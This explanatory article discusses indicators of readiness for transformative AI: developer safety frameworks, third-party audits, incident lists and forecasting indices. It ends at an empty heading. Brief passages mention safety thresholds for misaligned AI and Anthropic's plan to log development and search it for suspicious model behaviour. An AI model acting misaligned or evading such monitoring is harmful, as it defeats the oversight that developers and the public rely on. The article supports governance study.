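# Measuring readiness for transformative AI: safety frameworks, third-party audits, incident lists and other indicators

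## What readiness for transformative AI means and what can be observed

Readiness for transformative AI is the ability of AI developers, governments and society to prevent, notice and recover from serious harm caused by advanced AI. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers and forecasters have looked for facts that might indicate it, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules, whether outsiders check its claims, and whether accidents are listed publicly.

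Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined "transformative AI" by its effects, roughly as AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. A system that lacked many human abilities would still count if the few it had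 changed the world enough. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, most people who come across the short definition on its own misunderstand it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI defined by its ability to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on human intelligence testing. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and vision, and a total score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57% but got zero for storing new long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several rivals, arguing in part that human cognition is not really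 general either. Any assessment of readiness for AGI therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

### Readiness, capability and adoption

Scores like these measure capability, or what AI can do, but not whether anyone has prepared for it. Two companies could have equally capable models, but only one might be able to stop a thief from copying its model or notice a customer using it to plan an attack. Test scores also could not have shown the need for Anthropic's pause in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

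Readiness also differs from adoption, which is how well a country can put AI to use. Most national rankings with "AI readiness" or "AI preparedness" in their names measure adoption at least in part. For example, the Oxford Insights index rates 188 countries on their governments' capacity to implement AI (*The Sentience Readiness Index*, 2026). Steps that improve adoption can also reduce readiness. A government that moves its services online quickly does well in an adoption ranking, but *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon et al., 2025) treats heavy national reliance on digital services as a possible sign of vulnerability to AI-assisted cyberattack.

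An early discussion of readiness in this sense is Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, from October 2024. It explained why he was giving up his post as OpenAI's Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, in which he advised the company's executives and board. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He found the term AGI too binary, and used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for being able "to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern" AI systems as they grow more capable. He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when the time comes. He thought being on track would depend on how companies' safety culture developed, how regulation changed their incentives, and how hard the safety problems turned out to be.

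Brundage's verdict deserves some weight because he had information that few outsiders have and did not expect OpenAI's leadership to find it controversial. But he named no test that OpenAI had failed, so readers cannot repeat his assessment to see whether the answer has changed since 2024. Indicators are an attempt to make readiness something that can be reassessed.

Brundage also distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, which includes regulating OpenAI. A developer's readiness includes its tests, safeguards, protection against theft and willingness to hold a model back. The readiness of governments and the public is harder to define. Gandhi and colleagues divide it into three parts: vulnerability, the background conditions that expose a society to harm; coping capacity, the means of responding right after a shock; and adaptive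 capacity, the longer-term policies that lower the risk or the damage. For a biological attack, vulnerability would include the health of the population, coping capacity would include stockpiles of medicines, and adaptive capacity would include screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Both halves are needed because a careful developer can restrain only its own models. Gandhi and colleagues cite an argument that safeguards built into AI systems will protect less and less as training costs fall and other people deploy powerful systems without them. Measuring either half would have little point if the risk were fixed, but Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its size depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in the idea that builders can make AI safe, but anyone who measures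 readiness also assumes that choices affect the risk.

### Three things to count

The OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* (2008), a manual on chemical accidents, defines an indicator as an observable measure that gives insight into something hard to measure directly. Three candidates come up repeatedly for AI: adherence to safety frameworks, third-party audits and public incident lists. Hickman's *Announcing Indexes* (2025) describes a workshop where all three ranked highest when participants chose and weighted questions for the AGI Readiness Index of the forecasting site Metaculus.

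A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for responding when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, in September 2023, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes that first version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company has rewritten the policy several times; Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, and calls the framework voluntary. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by someone who worked out the idea with the AI-testing organisation METR, says such rules were originally meant to force companies to move early. If a company has declared that training a model with a certain ability is unsafe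 until certain protections exist, it needs to start on the protections before the ability arrives. That reasoning works only if the company keeps to the rule, so the proposed indicator is adherence rather than publication, which is much easier.

A third-party audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It goes further than a third-party evaluation, in which outsiders test a model but may learn little about how the company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that openness alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI companies, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take expertise to interpret. It adds that experience in other industries gives outsiders reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". An auditor with enough access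 could find out whether a safeguard exists, who can switch it off, and whether the company left unwelcome test results out of its public report.

Public incident lists record events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, though the threshold for inclusion differs between lists. Near misses belong on them because a harmless failure could have been a serious one. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, makes this point about chemical plants, where chance alone often decides whether a failed control leads to a small mishap or a catastrophe. One would expect a list to indicate preparedness because someone must have noticed each failure and been willing to report it, and because other developers can then fix the same fault in their own systems. But a long list is hard to interpret, since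 it may result from many accidents or from good reporting.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

In an office building, the inputs to fire safety are the alarms, extinguishers and fire warden that the owner pays for. The processes are the warden's alarm tests and fire drills, and the outcome is whether people get hurt when a fire breaks out. For an AI developer, the inputs are safety staff and money, the processes are tests and audits, and the outcome is whether harm occurs.

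The scheme has a long history outside AI. *Whatever can go wrong, need not go wrong* recounts that the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed in 1966 to judge health care by its structure (buildings, equipment, staff), its process (diagnosis, treatment) and its outcomes for patients. He adapted it from the input-process-output model of manufacturing, according to *Primary care team and its association with quality of care*. Inputs tend to be easy to count but weak evidence of quality. *Regionalization of Health Care in Head and Neck Cancer* warns that figures on personnel and equipment do not by themselves guarantee quality, and may not even be good indicators of the care patients receive. Similarly, the size of an AI company's safety team is weak evidence of readiness without information about what the team does and whether it can stop a release.

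Safety engineers also distinguish between leading and lagging indicators. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, uses "lagging indicators" to mean counts of events that have already happened, such as injuries. Leading indicators measure preventive work and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. HSE recommends using one of each for every important safeguard, so that routine checks and records of actual failures corroborate each other.

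The boundary between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found three kinds of measure in HSE's guide. In the office building, these would be the number of alarm tests the warden carried out on schedule, the number of alarms that failed when tested, and the number that failed in a real emergency. The first is a leading indicator and the last a lagging one, but the guide classes failures during testing sometimes as leading and sometimes as lagging. Hopkins was less concerned with the labels than with a problem they can hide: an organisation may keep strictly to its testing schedule and still find that much of the equipment does not work. An AI developer could likewise run every test in its framework on time and learn that its safeguards are easy to break, which a count of completed tests would not show.

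Lagging indicators can also mislead when they record the wrong kind of harm. Hopkins notes that Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which later exploded, had an impeccable record on injuries that keep people off work but managed its major hazards poorly. Falls and vehicle accidents have little to do with whether a plant will explode. Similarly, a low count of everyday chatbot errors would be poor evidence that a developer could prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

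All of these measures are affected by the gap between what an organisation publishes about itself (disclosure) and what it does (practice). In the office building, disclosure is the evacuation plan on the wall and practice is what people do when the alarm goes off. The plan can hang there for years after the last drill. OECD lists complacency, changes of personnel, poor training and lost institutional memory as the usual reasons practice drifts from plans in chemical safety. In AI, outsiders mostly see disclosure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, found the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced with its 2026 policy valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting. An audit can narrow the gap without closing it. HSE cautions that auditors may confirm that the right systems are in place without finding out whether they deliver safety.

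### The missing event

We cannot yet check any indicator of readiness for transformative AI against outcomes, because transformative AI has not arrived. Fire drills are easier to assess because buildings burn every year. Investigators can compare past fires to see whether people got out faster where the warden had held regular drills, and if drills made no difference, inspectors could stop counting them.

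Other industries face a milder form of this problem with rare disasters, and Hopkins describes two ways around it. One is to measure across a whole industry, which has enough deaths for a meaningful rate even though a single site may go years without one. This does not help with AI, because the count of AI catastrophes is zero across all developers and countries. The other is to count smaller, more frequent events that precede the large one, as a refinery counts leaks. This is more promising, and it is much of the reason for keeping incident lists. However, while engineers know how a leak of flammable gas becomes an explosion, people still disagree about which of today's AI incidents resemble the early stages of a catastrophe.

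Gandhi and colleagues accept that they are assessing resilience before any shock, with little or no past data, but argue that policymakers still need a structured forecast. In their trial run on Australia, they could collect facts about the country's emergency services and computer security and identify gaps worth closing. But without a baseline, either a defined ideal or comparable scores for other countries, it was hard to judge whether Australia's resilience was adequate. Similarly, one can see that a developer's audit record is better than last year's or a competitor's without knowing how good it needs to be.

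## Choosing the indicators

There are no past outcomes to check readiness indicators against, so anyone measuring readiness has to choose them by judgement. Forecasters have done this by voting in a workshop, by estimating how much each possible indicator would change their minds, and by working backwards from scenarios.

### The AGI Readiness Index

Metaculus began its AGI Readiness Index with a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. The organisers told participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030. Each participant could ask an imaginary oracle three questions about the world just before AGI arrived. As Hickman points out, asking about something you think you already know would waste a question, so the exercise favoured questions that were uncertain as well as important.

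Participants spent the rest of the workshop making the questions more specific and discarding the weaker ones. They disagreed about the likely answers, what readiness consists of and how much the questions overlapped. Overlap matters because a second question adds little if it almost always has the same answer as the first. Each person then distributed ten points among the questions, and eight scored highest. Two tied for first place, one about legislation that would require compliance with RSPs, third-party auditing and transparency, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. These two may also overlap, since a transparency law could create the list.

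Other questions in the index cover outside testing of frontier models and collaboration between companies on safety research. On the index's page, *AGI Readiness Index*, Metaculus also announced a question on a global treaty to share the benefits of AI. In July 2026 Metaculus was still running the index, with eight questions, under the name "AGI 2030 Readiness Index".

Metaculus users forecast the answer to each question. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. Using forecasts lets an index move before anything has happened. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a review of a similar index on American democracy, notes for example that a rise in the probability of cancelled elections from 10% to 50% would be alarming, but a record of past events would show no change.

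The review also notes that whoever selects the questions can bias the result. One of the democracy questions mentions payments into a cryptocurrency as possible bribery. Only Republicans had used that route at the time, so including it could make them look worse, and leaving it out could do the same to Democrats. The readiness index has a similar problem. If most people at a workshop already favour safety laws, a safety law will probably end up among the indicators. An opponent of such laws could then reasonably object that the index measures agreement with the participants.

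### Turning forecasts into a score

The index runs from -100 to 100, and Hickman describes it as a weighted average of its questions. Each question also has a direction, because a rising forecast is good news on some questions and bad news on others (Metaculus, 2025). The simplest rule that fits this description converts a forecast probability p of Yes into a score of 100(2p - 1), and reverses the sign where Yes is the bad answer. A good answer forecast with certainty scores 100, a bad one scores -100, and even odds score 0.

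The table applies this rule to three questions: Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents related to AI safety* (2025), the Metaculus user sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), and Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*.

| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Yes is | Score |
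|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government has a public list of AI safety incidents on 1 January 2030 | 50% (October 2025) | 42 | good | 0 |
| A company releases a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 75% (June 2026) | 63 | bad | -50 |
| Every frontier lab collaborates with another on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030 | 11% (June 2026) | 51 | good | -78 |

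With equal weights, the average is (0 - 50 - 78) / 3, or about -43. But the workshop did not weight the questions equally. If the incident list counts double, the average is (2 × 0 - 50 - 78) / 4, or -32.

A modest disagreement about weights can change the average about as much as eight months of news did by shifting opinion. In October 2025 the forecast probability that a company would release an untested model was only 60%, for a score of -20. Putting that older figure into the equally weighted average gives -33.

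The score of -43 is the average of the possible final scores, weighted by how likely forecasters think each one is. Each of the three questions will resolve to either -100 or 100, so their equally weighted average can only end up at -100, -33, 33 or 100. A score of -43 therefore does not mean that the world is 43% short of ready. If the answers tend to go together, for instance because one safety law brings several of them about, the score stays the same but final scores of -100 and 100 become more likely.

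Some questions add almost no information to such an index because their answers are already obvious. In October 2025, 33 Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that a global mechanism for distributing AI's benefits would exist before 2030. A question at that level scores -99 and lowers the index by nearly the same amount every month.

The small number of forecasters is another reason for caution. Metaculus users forecast what percentage of alignment experts in 2029 will consider the techniques for making AI behave as intended sufficient. Their median forecast was about 30% in March 2025, 41% in September and 20% in June 2026. They may have been responding to news, but only 25 people had answered by March 2025 and 37 by June 2026. In March 2025, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 18% to 50%. With so few forecasts spread so widely, a few new or revised ones can shift the median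 a long way.

The workshop participants imagined a world in which AGI arrives in 2030, whereas the forecasts are about what will exist around that date whether or not AGI is coming. A government that saw AGI approaching might set up an incident list in a hurry, so the chance of a list in the world the participants imagined could be higher than 50%.

### Measuring how informative a question is

Hickman says that the index drew partly on "conditional trees", a more demanding method from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), but deliberately left out the hard part. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked people how much each indicator would change their estimate of the probability of a precisely defined outcome, which was human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) caused by AI by 2100.

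FRI interviewed three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction, named earlier events that would make it look more likely, and re-estimated the risk assuming each event had happened. FRI offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions. Its staff turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of the risk if it did or did not occur.

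From these answers FRI calculated each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer would change someone's belief on average. There are several ways to put this into mathematics. The simplest is the expected size of the change:

VOI = P(C) × |P(U|C) - P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U|not C) - P(U)|

Here U is the outcome, C is the indicator event, and P(U|C) is the probability of the outcome if the event happens. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a law requiring safety audits at 40%. They think the risk would be 4% with the law and 14% without it. These figures are consistent, because 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 14 = 10. The VOI is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.8 percentage points.

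An event that would be far more shocking can have a lower VOI. If an event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, its VOI is only 0.8 points, because it will probably not happen and its absence would barely change anyone's mind. A question can also have a low VOI when its answer is very uncertain. The US incident list has a probability of 50%, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can be, but for someone who thinks the risk would be 9% with a list and 11% without one, its VOI is only one point.

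McCaslin and colleagues report VOI as a percentage of its maximum, which they interpret as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that answering a question is expected to resolve. For the audit law this share is small. One common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is p(1 - p), which is 0.09 when the risk is 10%. Learning the answer to the question about the law would lower this to an average of 0.4 × 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 0.0876, a reduction of less than 3%. With entropy, the usual measure in information theory, the reduction is just under 5%.

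The percentages in the study were also small. The best question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. A question about AI systems depriving people of rights or assets was second, at 3.6%. No single question is likely to remove much of the uncertainty about an event as distant as extinction by 2100, and an index of eight questions is unlikely to do much better.

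FRI compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, FRI's were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, FRI's were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

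This is good evidence that asking for informative questions helps, but the platforms' questions were easy to beat. People are drawn to forecasting questions because the events interest them, and the platforms were not trying to find clues about extinction. The ratings also came from only eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. VOI measures what would change someone's mind, which may not be what predicts the outcome. FRI has suggested checking from 2030, as questions resolve, whether forecasters revise their views as they expected.

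The ranking also depends on who is asked. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether researchers had managed to align AI. It is hard to tell why, because the two groups also disagreed about the risk. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical of it, and 13 of the 21 experts put it above 10%. A readiness index weighted by value of information would partly reflect the beliefs of whoever supplied the forecasts.

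The method has a bigger problem as a way to measure readiness. Its best question is a lagging indicator because it asks about mass deaths, and by the time anyone could answer Yes, it would be too late to prepare for that disaster. The voters at The Curve preferred laws and reporting systems, which could exist before any catastrophe.

### Working backwards from scenarios

AI Pathways, a 2023 project of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, started from policy. The institute, a non-profit, had just called for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI took off, whether one or several actors led, and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. In one, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the resulting alarm leads to a treaty banning the largest training runs.

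Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the group identified steps that the US government or leading AI companies could take, and small teams forecast the effects. For example, the median forecast probability that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. Such a comparison would help an official choose between policies much more than a list of votes would.

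However, scenarios provide indicators only for futures that somebody has imagined. The forecasts also drew on even fewer responses than those in the readiness index. About 20 people took part, and on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus itself warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

The main argument for voting is that it takes less work. A workshop can produce an index in a day or so, whereas FRI needed more than 20 interviews, 75 written questions and a large set of conditional forecasts. Hickman notes that an index could use VOI for its weights, so a group could vote on a shortlist and then collect conditional forecasts only for the indicators on it. This would at least show whether the participants' favourite indicators would change their own estimates of the risk.

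### How wording changes the measurement

However a group picks its topics, someone has to turn them into questions with resolution criteria. FRI's question writers looked for hypothetical cases where a question would resolve Yes even though the event they cared about had not happened, or No even though it had. The same check is useful for the readiness index.

The workshop's topic was a public list of incidents, but the Metaculus question is about a list maintained by the US federal government. It excludes private databases and lists kept by states, foreign governments or international bodies such as the OECD, whose incident database Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cites. The restriction makes sense if the aim is to find out whether the federal government is paying attention. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues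 that federal agencies are well placed to collect incident data because they can cover many industries and handle sensitive information. But a No in 2030 would be weak evidence that the public cannot learn about AI failures.

Requiring the list to be public also excludes systems that might work well. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary reporting hub inspired partly by a public catalogue of software flaws and partly by aviation's confidential reporting system. If the government built only the confidential part, companies might report more freely, but there would be no public list. Conversely, an agency could publish a few trivial incidents, never update the page and still have a list when the indicator is checked. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven dimensions on which such systems differ, including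 their policy goal, and a Yes-or-No question about whether a list exists misses most of them.

Progress towards an incident list may also fail to produce one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) supported two bills in Congress around the time the question opened. The Secure AI Act was meant to create a public database, while the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have required only a report on establishing one.

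The definition of an incident also matters. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the general definition would not cover a recent breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The closest category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, and the breach did no physical damage. AI Pathways defined a "moderate catastrophe" partly by whether it led a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern in public, so a disaster that governments preferred not to discuss would not qualify.

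The answers to the other two questions in the table depend partly on how many companies there are. One resolves Yes if *any* company releases *any* frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluation, even if its competitors have all their models tested. Suppose each company has a 95% chance of getting all its models evaluated, independently of the others. The chance of at least one lapse is then 23% with five companies and 40% with ten, even though each company is equally careful in both cases. The third question resolves Yes only if *every* frontier lab collaborates with another, so a single newcomer that works alone can change the answer from Yes to No.

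The evaluation question also covers only released models, so a company could use a more powerful model internally with no outside testing and the answer would not change.

The answer to the question on legislation depends heavily on which laws count. A question limited to federal law would exclude an Illinois law, enacted in July 2026, that comes close to what the workshop participants described. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the law requires leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check each year that they comply with them.

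Questions about federal rules also differ in what they count. A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative on whether the US would regulate AI before 2026 counted only bills that Congress passed and that became law. A Metaculus question on mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 also accepts regulations and executive orders, so a president could make the answer Yes without a vote in Congress. The next president could revoke an executive order, so a Yes based on one might be weaker evidence of lasting preparedness than a Yes based on a statute. The Metaculus forecast rose from 25% in October 2025 to 34% in June 2026.

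Precise criteria for an indicator cannot make up for vagueness in the promise it tracks. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts* describes its author's trouble writing forecasting questions about AI companies' commitments. Anthropic's RSP, for example, promised security good enough that attackers without state backing would be "unlikely" to steal a model, but did not define "unlikely". One person might take it to mean a chance below 50% and another a chance below 1%. Forecasters could predict whether a law requiring Anthropic to keep that promise would pass, but it would still be unclear what the company had to do.

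## Checking what developers' safety frameworks promise

To check whether a company follows its safety framework, one first has to read the public document and work out what it commits the company to. A framework starts with risk domains, the kinds of harm that worry the company, such as help with making biological weapons. In each domain, the company sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model too dangerous without extra protection, and describes the tests it will use to look for them. It ties safeguards to these thresholds, some to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and others to prevent misuse by customers. The company should also state when it will stop developing or releasing a model, and who decides.

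METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks twelve companies' policies for nine such elements.

| Element | What it covers | Policies that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Protection against misuse | 12 |
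| Halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building one | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Testing hard enough to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | When and how often to test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How the company will revise the policy | 12 |

Every company has a process for revising its policy, which is an easy commitment to make, but only eight give conditions for halting development, which could mean giving up a product. Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

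The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies. Cohere covers malware and illegal discrimination but leaves out autonomous AI because it considers research into that risk immature.

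### From threshold to consequence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold covers AI that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams. For this threshold, Anthropic currently assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to measure than other fields and partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to the other dangers.

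This threshold is reached if either Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, with automation plausibly a large part of the reason. At the doubled rate, one year would bring two years' normal progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to about 81-fold (9 × 9).

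Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold, so its staff have to judge. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold. It acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

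If Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour, and systematically check the model's alignment. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting unilaterally. For example, a developer should make a strong case that its model would not significantly help state-backed attackers, or malicious insiders up to the chief executive, to cause a catastrophe.

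Anthropic's experts then assess the danger in a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

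An outside review is required if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge it. At least one reviewer gets a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving its copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may already have given their approval by then.

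Crossing the threshold therefore leads to a report and perhaps a review, but not necessarily to a pause. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what competitors do, and it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. An outsider could check for the report and any review, but could not predict from the policy whether Anthropic would release the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more direct rule. It requires safeguards before release for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm ("High" capability), and during development as well for one that could open up unprecedented routes ("Critical" capability). But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, complained that OpenAI had not worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier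 of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capabilities in its upcoming model Astra.

### Counting frameworks

The simplest measure is whether a company has a safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a framework. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists four more that joined later, most recently in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

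Twelve out of twenty is the share of signatories with frameworks only if all twelve companies are signatories. When Alaga and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, four companies had frameworks, but one of them, the start-up Magic, was not among the original sixteen signatories. The correct share was therefore three out of sixteen (19%), not four out of sixteen (25%).

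*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the same twelve companies as signatories that had published frameworks by December 2025. Six of the other eight signatories, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices. The twelve companies make up 60% of the twenty signatories.

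The share depends on what counts as a framework. It rises to 70% if IBM and Samsung are counted as having one, and falls to 30% if a framework must have all nine of METR's elements. The share also leaves out companies that never signed. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework, and adding those two to the denominator lowers the share to 55%. The share will become less informative as laws in California and the EU push companies to publish.

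### Grading frameworks

A count of frameworks doesn't distinguish thin ones from thorough ones. Alaga and colleagues proposed grading each framework from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to help graders decide.

| Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
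| Robustness | Does it allow for surprises and failures? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? | Difficulty, competence, resources committed |
| Compliance | Will staff carry it out? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Can they carry it out? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Are the commitments clear and complete? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
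| External scrutiny | Do outsiders check it? | Expert review, implementation audits |

The first two criteria concern effectiveness, the next three adherence and the last two assurance. Graders could apply the criteria in a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, experts would grade the frameworks, read one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them and revise their grades. This process makes them consider one another's arguments, but they may defer to the most prominent participant. An audit would give graders access to confidential documents and interviews with staff. It is the slowest method and needs the company's cooperation, but it can help show whether safety staff have enough time and independence to do their jobs, which public documents seldom reveal.

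Alaga and colleagues did not grade any real frameworks. They advised against a single overall grade because a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it had an A for everything else. For anyone who wants a total, they suggested multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that a very low score on one would greatly reduce the total. But the weights in this formula would not affect the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, would double every company's total. The weights would have to be exponents to affect the ranking.

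Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, judging only the text, and published the reasons for all 780 scores. A company gets 0% for not mentioning a subject, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 50% for covering it moderately well and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Phrases such as "may consider" score lower than firm commitments.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, as the paper discloses. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Even so, a company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 51%.

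Anthropic's lead depends on the weighting. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, but Anthropic averaged 29% on the other three areas and OpenAI 33%.

All the frameworks share some gaps. No company states how much risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm would be too high. No company sets a measurable standard for its protections against misuse either, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed.

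The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded companies on the narrower question of whether they had done what they promised in Seoul. Its tracker covered the sixteen original signatories, which had until 10 February 2025 to publish their policies. The group found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

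### Three criteria applied to one passage

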